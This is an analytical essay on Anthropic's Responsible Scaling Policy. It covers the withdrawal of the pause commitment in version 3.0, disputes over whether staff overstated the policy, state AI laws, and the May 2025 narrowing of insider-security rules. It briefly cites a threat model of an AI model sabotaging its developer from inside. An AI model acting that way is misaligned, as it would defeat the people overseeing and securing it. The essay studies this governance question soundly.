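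Hubinger's account fits the literal words of his reply, but it fits the whole exchange less naturally. The critic wanted to know what Anthropic would do, and Hubinger offered the policy's text as the answer. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, thinks critics have taken the reply out of context, though he expects that colleagues did sometimes use the policy to dismiss criticism. The reply was also one employee's forum comment rather than an official company statement, though at least one colleague, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, marked his agreement with it.

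Habryka says Anthropic employees told him on more than a dozen occasions that the RSP bound the company "to a mast", an allusion to Odysseus, who had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could not steer towards the Sirens. Habryka had been asking employees about an earlier assurance that Anthropic would not push forward the state of AI capabilities, which he thought the company had broken. In almost every conversation, he says, they contrasted that vague assurance with the RSP, which they called an explicit commitment that he should hold them to. Some also told him that Anthropic was ready to pause if it could not protect its models from state-backed hackers.

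This is one person's memory of private conversations, and Habryka has long been critical of Anthropic. He gives few names and no transcripts. But he also says that Karnofsky's own statements on the subject were always clear and reasonable, which a critic who wanted only to discredit the company would have had little reason to say.

Anthropic's defenders also concede much of what he describes. Karnofsky writes that people could easily get the impression that the company was binding itself to pause, "and Anthropic is responsible for that". Thomas goes further, saying that the company's general tone, much of the text of version 1.0 and many employees' statements in 2023 and 2024 made the commitments sound far more ironclad than they are in version 3.0. He calls this poor judgement that deserves criticism, and includes himself among those who acted poorly.

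Thomas also gives reasons to judge Anthropic less harshly. No version of the policy explained exactly what a "commitment" was, how it would survive amendments, or what would happen if Anthropic violated it. He says the early versions were so ambiguous that you could "drive a truck through" the gaps. Anthropic had no secret internal version with clearer rules. He believes that Anthropic follows whatever policy it has published, and that outsiders should criticise it loudly when it does not.

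A current employee who supports version 3.0 has little to gain from such a concession, so it is stronger evidence that the impression was widespread than Habryka's memory is. The concession does not show that anyone set out to deceive. Habryka doubts that the senior employees who spoke to him were deceived, since they had helped to write the policy. He stresses how much they gained from its reputation, which made other people who worried about AI more willing to accept their work at Anthropic. That work has also made them very rich.

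The philosopher Robert Long thinks part of this dispute is about what "commitment" means, but he does not think that excuses anyone. In his view, an employee who called the policy a commitment either should have fought the change or should now say openly that Anthropic decided to break that commitment.

### Karnofsky's earlier writing

Karnofsky can fairly say that he never presented these policies as unconditional promises. METR, which had worked on the idea with him, published an introduction to it in September 2023 and suggested wording for an escape clause. Under the clause, a company could continue its work if the risk from other developers was unacceptably high and it had tried every other way of preventing that risk. It would have to tell its employees, board and the authorities that its own work was no longer safe.

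His 2023 essay *We're Not Ready* argued that people with very different views of the risk could support conditional pauses, which would make good regulation easier to pass. A later report, *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, suggested that a company could reserve the right to stop complying if a rival that ignored such commitments was close to building more capable models. Commenters on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* searched these works for a contradiction. The closest they found was a passage in the report about delaying AI "if needed", which makes no exception for a race, but the report includes that exception later.

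This is a good defence of Karnofsky, whom both Habryka and Thomas accept has been consistent, but it helps Anthropic less. METR's staff had advised the company on version 1.0, and their suggested wording came out only a week after it. Yet Anthropic wrote a much narrower exception and did not add a clause about ordinary competitors until a year later. Habryka argues that if the promise had always depended on what other companies did, Anthropic could have stated this directly in the policy. He says no employee other than Karnofsky ever described it to him that way.

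### Who relied on the promise

Ó hÉigeartaigh asked Anthropic's staff when the company had decided that its commitments depended on a favourable environment. He argued that the point of a commitment is that people can rely on it when the environment is unfavourable. He said that Anthropic and its staff had used the policy to dismiss critics, to recruit people who cared about safety, and to argue for voluntary commitments at a time when governments were more willing to consider stricter regulation. He thought it plausible, but could not confirm, that the policy had also helped attract investors who cared about safety.

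Thomas replied that the RSP definitely played some role in recruitment, though talk of not pushing the frontier had mattered more. He regretted any part he had played, but recalled being fairly open that he thought a unilateral pause unlikely. He said the aim on regulation had been to make conditional rules easier to pass by showing that they worked. Sensible thresholds turned out to be extremely hard to write years ahead, he said, and the voluntary trial had at least kept a bad idea out of the law. He declined to discuss fundraising, except to say that Anthropic's first major investment round came well before the policy.

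Karnofsky suspects there is some truth in the claims about reliance, but he is surprised by how few specifics he has seen about who promised what and who made important decisions because of it. He has a point. The commenter aysja writes that people chose careers because of the pause commitment, but names nobody. Bloom reports what employees told him, but not a decision he made as a result. People who joined Anthropic because of the policy might not want to say publicly that they regret it, so their silence is weak evidence that there are no such people. Thomas's answer on recruitment is the best evidence that such people exist.

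Habryka thinks the damage went well beyond Anthropic. He recalls that about three years earlier, people worried about AI had to choose between urging governments to slow it down directly and asking companies to promise to slow down if their models became dangerous. He calls the work on the second plan a huge waste and estimates that it took up around 60% of the field's talent and funding. Much of this went to organisations such as METR and Apollo, which develop the tests that would have triggered the promises.

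Others dispute this history. A METR commenter replied that only two or three of METR's current employees had held full-time technical safety jobs before joining. Another commenter then listed fourteen people at METR with earlier ties to the field. Karnofsky argued that the interest in testing came before the idea of conditional promises and had other benefits. Habryka's 60% figure is an impression rather than a count, and when questioned he scaled back a similar claim about how much of Anthropic's own safety work the RSP had driven. Many of the people he has in mind were also relying on the general idea of such policies, which Anthropic promoted but did not invent.

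The timing gives the critics a stronger argument. Thomas says that many Anthropic staff could see early discussion of something like version 3.0 by January 2025, and that more could see near-final drafts for at least three months before its release. In March 2025, a month after Karnofsky began pressing for the change, Anthropic published version 2.1, in which it still described the RSP as a "public commitment not to train or deploy" dangerous models without adequate safeguards. It also said that the safeguards the policy required, which included protecting the weights from state-level attackers, were "achievable with sufficient investment and advance planning".

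Mowshowitz confirmed that the board approved version 3.0 only very recently, and a company cannot announce every change its staff discuss before it makes a decision. But many people outside Anthropic were deciding in 2025 whether to work for it, support it or copy its policy. They would have wanted to know that the person it had hired to work on the RSP thought the central promise was a mistake. Anthropic announced the change openly in the end, but its silence during that year counts against its candour.

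### Why breaking a bad promise should still cost something

One observer, 1a3orn, noticed that opponents of the change tended to talk about duties and broken promises, while supporters talked about consequences. Habryka replied that both were right. He thinks the old policy was obviously unworkable for a company with Anthropic's aims and that Anthropic should never have published it. He therefore thinks Anthropic was right to abandon it, but that people should still hold the company accountable for breaking its promise.

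These views are compatible because they concern different decisions. Anthropic decided in 2023 to make a promise and in 2026 to withdraw it. The second decision can be right even if the first was careless, but the people who trusted the promise have still lost something. Similarly, under contract law, a builder who finds that a job will be ruinous may be wise to walk away, but often still owes the customer compensation.

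Good consequences also depend on companies being penalized for breaking promises. No court enforces the RSP, so the main penalty for breaking it is that people become angry and stop trusting the company. Mowshowitz points out that Karnofsky treats this anger as a reason to make fewer commitments, even though it gave the company a reason to keep them. If outsiders forgave every broken promise that had become inconvenient, they could not use a promise to predict what a company would do under pressure.

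A commenter on Karnofsky's post compares the promise to pause with nuclear deterrence. Retaliating may achieve nothing once an enemy has fired its missiles, but a country still wants its enemy to believe it would retaliate, because that belief may prevent the attack. Similarly, a credible promise to pause might have helped prevent a race, even if pausing in the middle of one does little good. The commenter is not sure it would have worked. If Karnofsky is right that some rivals would welcome a pause, the promise could not have deterred them.

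Neither Habryka nor Mowshowitz demands that Anthropic pause merely because it once said it would. Habryka would like the company to stop scaling and campaign for a general pause, but he thinks stopping because of the RSP would be a mistake, because Anthropic would look as if it had sabotaged itself with an accidental promise and now wanted to hold everyone else back.

They think people should now believe Anthropic's promises less. When Thomas wrote that the company was now "committed" to reporting on its internal models, Habryka objected to the word and suggested "intending". Thomas offered "committed to under this policy", which Mowshowitz also rejected. Mowshowitz still expects Anthropic to behave better than its least careful rivals, but by choice rather than because it has bound itself. He credits it for standing its ground in its dispute with the US Department of War, and he puts more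 hope in a stand a company takes today than in one it promises to take later. He has said that if Anthropic ever pauses for an extended period at significant cost, he will publicly admit he was wrong about it.

Karnofsky worries that companies will be afraid to admit mistakes if people hold a strong presumption against loosening their policies. He wants changing a policy to involve some friction, but he thinks people should judge each change on its merits. One of Mowshowitz's readers lost all faith in Anthropic's statements, but is distressed that people punish it more for breaking safety promises than they punish OpenAI, which in the reader's view never took safety seriously.

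Such a difference in treatment could teach companies to promise nothing. But much of what Anthropic lost in February 2026 was credit it had earned by promising to pause. Rivals that never made that promise never had the credit, so withdrawing it does not by itself rank Anthropic below them. It would be unfair to go further and treat a company that made a serious attempt and then admitted failure as worse than one that never tried.

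### The earlier assurance about the frontier

The critics judge Anthropic's future promises partly by an earlier episode. Bloom says Anthropic employees told him in 2022 that the company "commits to not push the frontier", meaning that it would not release models more capable than anyone else's. They offered this as a reason to worry less about a safety-minded company joining the race. He says Anthropic later abandoned that position and the RSP became the new reason not to worry, until the company weakened that too. Mowshowitz also had the impression that Anthropic would not push the frontier. He writes that people made major life decisions based on that impression, and that Anthropic must have known but never corrected them. By early 2026, he regarded its models as clearly the most advanced available.

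The evidence for this first promise is much weaker. Mowshowitz accepts that Anthropic may never have strictly made it, and that the message may have grown stronger as people repeated it. Habryka says the evidence is largely private and looks ambiguous from outside, while the RSP has "great receipts". But Thomas confirms that employees did talk this way and that it helped with recruitment.

Two episodes are a short record, and they may share a cause. If Anthropic's staff underestimated competitive pressure in 2022, they probably still underestimated it in 2023, so the second failure adds less evidence than an unrelated one would. Critics are also more likely to remember the assurances that failed than the ones that held.

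In both episodes, people came to believe in a firmer promise than Anthropic was prepared to keep, and the company benefited from that belief. Honest overconfidence could explain the first episode, but it is a weaker explanation for the second because, by Habryka's account, employees knew that people felt misled about the frontier and offered the RSP as the promise that would be different.

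## The case that the policy never constrained the company

Some critics had never expected the policy to stop Anthropic from building or releasing a model, so they did not feel betrayed by version 3.0. Several of them had explained why in the autumn of 2023, within weeks of the first version. They objected to a company writing its own safety rules, so better drafting would not have satisfied them.

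### The objections of 2023

In *Taking control*, a paper written for the UK's AI Safety Summit of November 2023, Miotti (2025) argued that scaling policies put the burden of proof in the wrong place. In most dangerous industries, a company must show that its plans are safe before it goes ahead, but under a scaling policy an AI company may continue until tests show that a model is dangerous. Those tests find only what their designers thought to look for, and people often discover a model's abilities long after its release. The company also decides how much risk to accept and whether a rival's recklessness justifies breaking the policy, and it faces no penalty for breaking it. Miotti quoted the physicist Max Tegmark, who thought "responsible scaling" sounded like the work of the lobbyists who coined "clean coal".

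Miotti's complaint about the burden of proof fits the general idea of a scaling policy better than Anthropic's practice. Anthropic applied ASL-3 to Claude Opus 4 as a precaution, which was close to what Miotti wanted, although the company judged the test results itself. Miotti also complained that a scaling policy need not say whether the company would pause after finding a danger. Version 1.0 did say, but the complaint fits version 3.0 quite well.

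In *Responsible scaling policies are risk management done wrong* (2023), Simeon Campos, who was then working on international AI standards, compared the policies with safety rules in other industries. The US nuclear regulator sets a limit on risk, such as one damaged reactor core in 10,000 years, and reactor designers have to show that they meet it. Anthropic set no such limit. In version 1.0 it called an ASL-3 model "unlikely" to survive on its own in the real world, without saying whether that meant one chance in ten or one in a thousand. Without a number, outsiders could not show that the company had accepted too much risk.

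Campos also attacked what he called the "white knight clause", an escape clause that lets a company race ahead because it thinks its rivals are worse. He argued that every AI company considers itself one of the good ones, so every company could use it. He was glad that Anthropic had adopted only a weak form of the clause, but Anthropic broadened it a year later.

Defenders told Campos that the first version was only a start and that companies would become more ambitious. He asked for an example of an industry where that had happened within five years. Aviation became safer over decades, after many crashes. Given the companies' record, he did not expect them to adopt ambitious policies unless governments intervened.

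Anthropic has since done something close to what he proposed. He wanted companies to admit that making strong promises unilaterally would hurt them in the race, and to publish separately what would keep the risk acceptable. Version 3.0 similarly separates Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the industry. Someone who shared his view could find the rewrite more honest without thinking it made anyone safer.

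The people who developed the idea of responsible scaling policies did not claim that the policies were enough. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) warned that voluntary commitments would be "insufficient to adequately contain risks from AI". The warning is in a paragraph that METR revised a month after publication, because readers worried that METR would seem to be offering the policies as a substitute for regulation. Paul Christiano, who did much of the thinking behind the idea, wrote in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (2023) that such policies would create urgency and make a pause more likely, but could not replace regulation.

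Both sides therefore wanted laws, but they disagreed about whether voluntary policies would lead to good ones. One reader told Campos that writing such policies into law would make stricter rules easier to pass later, and that AI's growing economic importance would keep giving lawmakers new opportunities to pass them. Campos feared that companies would promote a weak version and that lawmakers would accept it because it would seem to require no choice between safety and progress.

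### Promises that fall due

After version 3.0 came out, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that advanced AI could kill everyone, said that as far as he could recall, every AI company that promised to later do something safe and expensive would "renege as soon as the bill comes due". His one exception, quoted in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, was Demis Hassabis, who turned down higher offers for DeepMind so that he could sell it to Google with an ethics board, though Google then broke its promises about the board. Yudkowsky said he would have felt betrayed if he had ever had the slightest faith in the RSP. He asked people to stop being surprised each time a promise turned out to be empty.

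He wants people to judge his cynicism only by how promises end, not by new promises or early signs of hope. This sensibly guards against mistaking announcements for results. But he spoke from memory and gave no list, so nobody can check how many promises companies kept. Kept promises also attract less attention than broken ones.

Anthropic's record includes at least one partial counterexample. It had promised to protect any model that might help people make weapons, and it released Opus 4 with the protections against misuse in place, although it had narrowed the matching security requirement days earlier. Anthropic described the burden as reasonable, so Yudkowsky could reply that this promise was easy to keep. His claim is more convincing if it covers only promises that would threaten a company's place in the race, such as a promise to pause.

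The journalist Garrison Lovely concluded that self-regulation "is and has always been a farce". He credited Anthropic with standing up to authoritarianism, but thought AI companies were more alike than different. In his view, a company that joins a race because it thinks its presence makes the race safer can never decide to leave. "Never" may be too strong, since Karnofsky can imagine circumstances that would justify a pause, but Anthropic can use its original argument for joining the race whenever someone suggests stopping.

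For people who already held these views, version 3.0 is weak evidence about Anthropic in particular. Suppose, for illustration, that an observer thinks there is a 60% chance that a company is trustworthy, and expects 95% of trustworthy companies and 99% of untrustworthy ones to drop a pause commitment under competitive pressure. If the company drops the commitment, the observer's estimate falls only to 59%, whereas if it keeps the commitment, the estimate rises to about 88%.

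This argument holds only if the observer expected trustworthy companies to make the same change under pressure. Someone who predicted the change because they thought Anthropic was unusually dishonest also learns little from it, but they already had little trust in the company.

The change is more informative about voluntary promises in general. Mowshowitz argues that people who predicted the commitments would fail have earned credibility as forecasters, and those who relied on the commitments have lost some. If even a company that took its promise seriously could not keep it, other companies' promises deserve less weight, and the case for binding all companies by law is stronger.

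### Public relations or pressure

Critics who think the policy never constrained Anthropic explain this in different ways. Some think the company published it for show. Others think its leaders and staff meant what they wrote but gave in to financial and competitive pressure.

Both groups took part in a discussion in May 2025, after Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, criticised Anthropic's change to the security requirement. One commenter had long assumed that scaling policies were play-acting, meant only to make the company look responsible and its models look powerful. If a policy got in the way of a release, the commenter expected the company to rewrite the policy or the tests. The commenter did see some evidence against this view, because Anthropic keeps a public page of its changes, which would be odd if it were consciously planning to cheat.

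Greenblatt replied that Anthropic's employees did not regard the policy as public relations, and he guessed that Dario Amodei did not either. He still mostly agreed that it was toothless. Where the policy called for judgement, he thought Amodei and Kaplan would settle the matter by what they found reasonable. If Anthropic could not meet even that standard, he expected its leaders to do what they thought best anyway. They might interpret the wording to allow it, edit the policy in ways they could defend, or loosen it substantially on the grounds that other companies' precautions were worse. He did not expect them to break a clear procedural rule on purpose.

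Nine months later, Anthropic loosened the policy substantially and gave competition as a main reason. Greenblatt's forecast was imprecise because it allowed for several possibilities, but it described Anthropic's behaviour better than a prediction that the company would keep its promise or one that it would secretly break it.

Other commenters described how sincere people could end up there. One expected that people inside the company would not feel they were cutting corners, because each change would seem like a necessary update, obvious only in hindsight. Another thought the staff's integrity was "no match for the forces that they are being tested with". Anthropic's employees have strong financial reasons to believe that fast progress is inevitable and that AI can be made safe, and they cannot discuss most of their work with outsiders who might disagree.

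Rob Bensinger, whom Mowshowitz quotes, blames people's character more than their circumstances. He thinks he would have better predicted how Anthropic and OpenAI behaved if he had assumed that many of their staff would excuse broken promises with shallow arguments about the greater good.

Version 3.0 is evidence that the policy was more than a show. A company that cared only about appearances could have kept its popular promise and repeatedly found that its models were just below the threshold. Karnofsky says he felt pressure to reach that kind of conclusion. Anthropic instead gave up the promise and accepted the criticism. Some employees also expressed regret, which fits a sincere policy better than a publicity exercise.

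If the policy was for show, readers should also be suspicious of Anthropic's Risk Reports. If the staff were sincere but under pressure, the reports may be honest, but the company will still break a promise that becomes too hard to keep, and more principled leaders might not help much. One commenter trusted Google DeepMind slightly more than Anthropic because Google already has the money, computing power and staff it needs, so it has less reason to take risks to gain ground. Greenblatt guessed that outsiders on LessWrong were too pessimistic about Anthropic's leaders and that its employees were too optimistic.

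He also thought a toothless policy could be useful. If the company writes a security standard in advance, outsiders know what to expect, even if the company later fails to meet it. Disclosure rules could make it widely known when independent experts think the risk is high. The policy might also help Anthropic's leaders resist investors who want them to spend less on safety.

### How the policy changed the work on jailbreaks

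Karnofsky gives the best evidence that the policy changed what Anthropic did. He believes that without something very like the RSP, Anthropic would not have made its models as resistant to jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model past its safeguards) for weapons-related requests. Anthropic's researchers prioritized the ASL-3 classifiers largely because of the policy.

Once Anthropic had invented the classifiers, engineers had to build them into the systems that serve customers, and keep those systems fast and cheap. Other staff dealt with complaints when the classifiers blocked harmless requests, and decided which customers could have exemptions. Companies that offer Claude on their own platforms had to run the same protections. The people involved had different managers, priorities and opinions about what was dangerous. The Responsible Scaling Officer met regularly with many departments to keep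 them working towards the standard. Later, when someone suggested changing a protection, colleagues often pointed out that Anthropic would have to explain the change in the next update to its public report on the safeguards.

Karnofsky works for Anthropic and cannot know what would have happened without the policy. But he was arguing for replacing much of it, he also reports its failures, and he is unsure whether this goal deserved so much effort. A comparison with rivals also supports him. In May 2025, Greenblatt thought that OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro were about as likely as Opus 4 to need ASL-3 protections but had much worse protections. By February 2026, according to Anthropic, some other companies had introduced similar classifiers.

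The policy therefore changed Anthropic's priorities and was more than publicity, but this does not show that it would have stopped the release of a model. The classifiers were ready when Anthropic released Opus 4, so the company did not have to choose between following the policy and releasing the model.

The lack of a pause under the policy does not prove the sceptics right either. If the threat of a delay always got safeguards built in time, an effective policy would never stop anything. The real test would be a model that was ready before its safeguards could be. The policy led Anthropic to build the safeguards it could manage, but its leaders expected that they might soon face such a model, and they removed the pause commitment before it could be tested. That removal is better evidence for the sceptics than the lack of a pause.

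### What California and New York made into law

Defenders can also point to the policy's influence on legislation. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for legislators, explains that the law's main duties apply to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. Each must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and comply with it. The framework must describe the developer's capability thresholds, its safeguards, and how it decides whether to deploy a model, which are also the main elements of an RSP.

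SB 53 partly addresses Miotti's complaint about enforcement, because a company that breaks its own published rules can now face a penalty of up to $1 million. But the company still writes those rules, and the committee notes that the bill prescribes no particular standards. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) explains that a developer can also change its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

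In December 2025, Anthropic praised SB 53 for making sure that companies' transparency practices "can't be abandoned quietly later". Anthropic withdrew its pause commitment two months later and publicly explained why. The commitment was in the RSP, not in the separate compliance framework, but even if SB 53 had covered the RSP, it would have required little more than a public explanation.

Nobody knows exactly how much Anthropic influenced SB 53. The committee traces the bill to a state working group, which the governor set up after vetoing a stricter bill in 2024. But Anthropic endorsed SB 53, saying it would "formalize practices" that Anthropic and many other companies already followed, and lawmakers probably found it easier to defend requiring what companies already did. They also weakened the bill to meet objections, removing independent audits and cutting the maximum penalty from $10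 million.

New York went further at first. Its RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, banned large developers from deploying a model that would create an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", and required an independent audit every year. The governor had signed it on condition that legislators amend it. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that the amendments of March 2026 removed the ban and the audits, and copied the framework requirements from California. The amended act takes effect in January 2027, so New York dropped the ban before any company had to obey it. Governments can also abandon a demanding rule before it applies, which weakens the case for expecting law to be firmer than a company's promise.

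Lawmakers in both states chose a light version, as Campos had feared. Not all companies promoted it, however, and some industry groups opposed even SB 53. Campos's opponent was right that scaling policies would be written into law, and may still be right that stricter rules will follow. A commenter on Karnofsky's essay pointed out that under the European Union's code of practice, companies are already supposed to go ahead only if they determine that the risks are acceptable. That is closer to a duty to stop, but the company still makes the first judgement.

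The sceptics' argument therefore supports only some kinds of law. A law that makes a company follow its own policy would not have kept the pause commitment in place, because Anthropic could have changed the policy first. Lawmakers would have to set the limit themselves and let someone outside the company decide whether a model is within it. Miotti proposed such a rule in 2023, which would have required developers to present positive evidence of safety before building a model above a certain size.

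## The security requirement narrowed days before it applied

Some sceptics had predicted that Anthropic would rewrite any requirement that got in the way of a release. Their best example before version 3.0 comes from May 2025. On 14 May, Anthropic narrowed its security requirement so that it had to be able to stop fewer of its own employees from stealing a model. On 22 May, it released Claude Opus 4, the first model it protected under that requirement.

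Anthropic had been preparing for ASL-3 since it launched Claude Sonnet 3.7, which had improved on some tests related to biological weapons. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company wanted the safeguards working before they became mandatory, and it expected to find faults in them.

Opus 4 did clearly better than Sonnet 3.7 on some of the weapons tests, and some outside testers found it qualitatively different from any model they had tested before. Anthropic ruled out the need for ASL-4. It judged that Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model, had not come near the ASL-3 threshold. Greenblatt, of Redwood Research, doubted that anyone had good enough evidence to rule that out.

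### What the footnote changed

The ASL-3 Security Standard requires Anthropic to be "highly protected" against a list of possible thieves that includes criminal hackers, terrorist organisations, corporate espionage teams, Anthropic's employees, and state programmes that attack many targets at once. It does not cover state programmes that single out Anthropic, nor does it cover about ten other groups with the resources of a state. In May 2025, Anthropic changed only a footnote about employees and kept both lists the same.

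In version 2.1, Anthropic promised controls against "most insider risk", excluding only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning very capable employees whom a government had recruited or coerced. Version 2.2 narrowed the promise to "basic" insiders, excluding "sophisticated" insiders and anyone compromised by a state.

"Sophisticated" here describes an insider's access rather than their skill. A sophisticated insider is anyone who has continuing access to "systems that process model weights" or can request temporary access, which could include a new recruit. A basic insider is anyone without such access, and could be a brilliant engineer. The definitions overlap, because an employee who could request access but has not done so fits both.

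| Possible thief | Version 2.1 | Version 2.2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Employee without access to systems that process the weights | Covered | Covered |
| Employee who has such access or can request it | Covered, as part of "most insider risk" | Excluded |
| Employee compromised by a state | Excluded if highly sophisticated | Excluded |
| Criminals, terrorists and corporate espionage teams | Covered | Covered |
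| State programme that singles out Anthropic | Excluded | Excluded |

Excluding all state-compromised employees made little difference, because the standard already left out states that targeted Anthropic through its staff. The important change concerned employees with access who might act for themselves, for criminals or for a rival company.

Anthropic gave its reasons in the changelog. For weapons, it was worried about large numbers of people using a model without safeguards. It thought a jailbreak that works on almost any request was more likely to cause this than theft. It said few employees could steal a model, so they did not significantly affect the risk. For automated AI research, it was worried about a model sabotaging the company from inside, which generally does not require stealing the weights. Anthropic called the update a "minor revision" on its public page of changes.

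The argument about weapons is a reasonable way to set priorities, but the argument about automated research fits poorly with the rest of the policy. In version 2.2, Anthropic still required the ASL-3 Security Standard, which is meant to protect model weights from theft, for any model that could fully do the job of an entry-level researcher. The company had little reason to require that standard unless theft mattered at that threshold, and if it did, the argument is no reason to ignore the employees with the best opportunity to steal the weights.

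### Greenblatt's objections

Greenblatt published his criticism the day after Anthropic released Opus 4. He did not accept that the change was minor, because nobody outside Anthropic knew how many employees it excluded. The company had said that relatively few employees might be capable of theft, but it gave no figure and did not explain what counted as a system that processes weights. Greenblatt first guessed that the change excluded everyone who could work with the weights other than through a secure, restricted interface. At an AI company, that could be a large share of the technical staff.

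If the share was large, he thought the change would also weaken protection against outsiders. Organised criminals often work through an employee's access, so he doubted that Anthropic could be highly protected against them unless it also aimed to withstand the employee. The staff would also lose a simple way of judging the company's security. An employee who knows about security can ask how easily they could take the weights themselves and complain if it seems too easy, but they have less basis for complaint if the standard does not cover people like them.

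Greenblatt had some sympathy for Anthropic's reasoning about the weapons threshold, and thought one could argue that the new requirement was strict enough for it. But he pointed out that thieves might want a model for its commercial value, and that a stolen model could then spread widely while people learned to get more dangerous help from it.

Greenblatt objected much more strongly on automated research. He guessed that an AI system able to replace an entry-level researcher would make AI research about one and a half times as fast, because it would work quickly and cheaply and do some narrow tasks better than people. A less careful company or a hostile government that obtained the model could speed up its own research too. Anthropic's argument was about a model that turns against its developer, but Greenblatt was worried about what other people would do with the model, and protecting against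 the first danger does not remove the second.

Greenblatt also objected to relying on ASL-3 security for every model between the threshold that triggered it and the threshold for the next level. For automated research, Anthropic did not have to protect the weights against state-level thieves until AI could cause a "dramatic acceleration" in progress, which it defined as roughly two years of progress in one. He thought AI research might be going about five times as fast by then, and that Anthropic might be late in measuring the speedup.

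A requirement that was adequate for Opus 4 could therefore still apply to models far more valuable to a thief. Greenblatt suggested requiring ASL-4 security, which Anthropic had not yet defined, as soon as a model could replace an entry-level researcher. He noted that even ASL-4 security was not meant to withstand a state's most determined efforts.

In the new footnote, Anthropic committed to keep strengthening its protections as it prepared for higher security levels. In its announcement of ASL-3, it listed defences against "more sophisticated insider threats" among the things it would continue to improve. It set no date for either. These statements make it less likely that Anthropic had lost interest in the problem, but they do not replace the requirement it had removed.

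When a reader asked why a company that cared about safety would resist stronger security, Greenblatt replied that strong security can be a heavy burden on researchers. A randomly chosen colleague might have to inspect all the code and commands whenever someone worked directly with the weights, and the office might have to be cut off from the internet. Greenblatt accepted that Anthropic could reasonably decide such measures were not worth the burden for Opus 4, but objected that it had made this decision at the last minute, so outsiders couldn't tell whether it had been meeting the old requirement.

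### Whether Anthropic was already breaking the rule

Greenblatt asked why Anthropic would lower the requirement just before the release if its safeguards already met it. He suspected they met the new footnote but not the old one. Under the policy, the ASL-3 Security Standard applied as soon as Anthropic decided it could not rule out needing it. If the company decided this before 14 May and its safeguards fell short of the old wording, it may have been breaking its own policy until the wording changed.

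He listed several ways Anthropic could have stayed within the rules. It might have briefly met the old requirement with measures that were too costly to keep up. It could also have deleted any copies of the weights outside secure storage until the new version took effect. Or a security assessment that the policy did not require might have found a weakness at the last minute, leading Anthropic to put temporary protections in place.

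If the full safeguards were not ready, the policy let the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve temporary measures that gave the same level of assurance, such as storing the weights on an isolated network. They had to share the plan with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. If no such measure was adequate, Anthropic had to delete the weights.

Greenblatt's last explanation was that Anthropic did not decide until after 14 May that Opus 4 might need ASL-3. He hoped this was wrong, because it would mean the company had made a major safety decision only about a week before the release. He thought it would be especially bad if staff had delayed the tests until the requirement was easier to meet.

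Anthropic's own account is consistent with this explanation. The company called its use of ASL-3 a precaution and was still testing Opus 4 when it released the model. If the protections were voluntary on 14 May, Anthropic could not have broken the rule by falling short of them. But it also wrote that it "could not rule out" the need for ASL-3, which was enough to make the standard compulsory. Whether the protections were voluntary on 14 May therefore depends on when Anthropic reached that conclusion, and it does not give the date in the changelog.

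A more ordinary explanation is that staff noticed the problem while documenting their compliance. Before Anthropic could release a model under ASL-3, it had to write an internal report arguing that it met each part of the standard. Someone writing that report would have had to decide what "most insider risk" meant, perhaps for the first time, which would explain why the change came just before the release.

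An outsider could tell from a few records which of these explanations is right. The most useful would give the date when Anthropic decided it could not rule out that the model had reached the threshold. If that date was after 14 May, the company did not break the rule, though people could still ask whether it delayed the decision. If it was earlier, the internal report on the safeguards would show which version of the footnote staff used, and the board's papers would show whether anyone approved temporary measures.

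Early drafts of the amendment would also help. A draft written months earlier would suggest that Anthropic was clarifying what it had always meant, while one written just after a failed assessment would support Greenblatt's suspicion. Anthropic could disclose the dates, and the number of employees each version covered, without helping a thief. The yearly outside review of procedure could check the dates.

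Greenblatt did not think a temporary lapse in security for Opus 4 mattered much, partly because the weapons threshold was supposed to include a safety margin. He guessed that if every AI model available at the time had no safeguards, the expected toll would be about 50,000 deaths a year. That figure is an average of the possible outcomes, weighted by likelihood, and is far below the toll from the threats to human existence that worry him most.

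He also gave Anthropic credit for publishing and explaining the change, and thought most other companies had worse policies. But he warned readers not to assume that he had published all his concerns, because such criticism took a lot of his time and had other downsides for him. If other experts feel the same way, their silence is weak evidence that a company is following its policy. He wanted much more outside visibility, auditing and public risk assessment before anyone relied on such policies to keep people safe.

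### The companies that host the models

The footnote caused another dispute six months later. Customers can use Claude through Amazon, Google and Microsoft, whose data centres therefore hold copies of the weights. Habryka's *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* (2025) argued that this arrangement probably violated the policy.

Anthropic had promised to be highly protected against corporate espionage teams, and Habryka took this to include any such team at the three cloud companies. He thought that a team backed by a senior executive could probably obtain the weights from its own company's data centres. If so, Anthropic was not protected against one of the groups on its list.

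Habryka considered whether the policy excluded the cloud companies in some other way. They might have counted among the ten or so groups with the resources of a state, but he thought a list that included Amazon and Google would have to be much longer than ten. They might also have counted as "insiders", but everyone he asked thought that meant people who worked at Anthropic. He had sent Anthropic roughly the same argument a month or two earlier. He published it on the day Anthropic announced that Microsoft would host Claude, because he suspected, without being confident, that Microsoft's security was weaker.

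Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, thanked Habryka for holding the company accountable but denied that it had broken the policy. He could not discuss particular partners, but said that Anthropic applied its ASL-3 protections everywhere it deployed its models, including in the cloud, and had made no exceptions. His answer was consistent with version 2.2, which required Anthropic to document how models in a partner's data centres would meet the standard. In its report on the ASL-3 safeguards, Anthropic had also required partners to have equivalent controls, including protections against insiders.

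Habryka asked whether this meant that the cloud companies could not obtain the weights even if a senior executive wanted them to. He agreed that if they could not, Anthropic was meeting its commitment. According to Habryka, Clinton replied in a brief email that the May update had dealt with the concern by excluding sophisticated insiders. Clinton had first said that the protections covered the cloud, but now suggested that the policy did not require protection against some of the people there.

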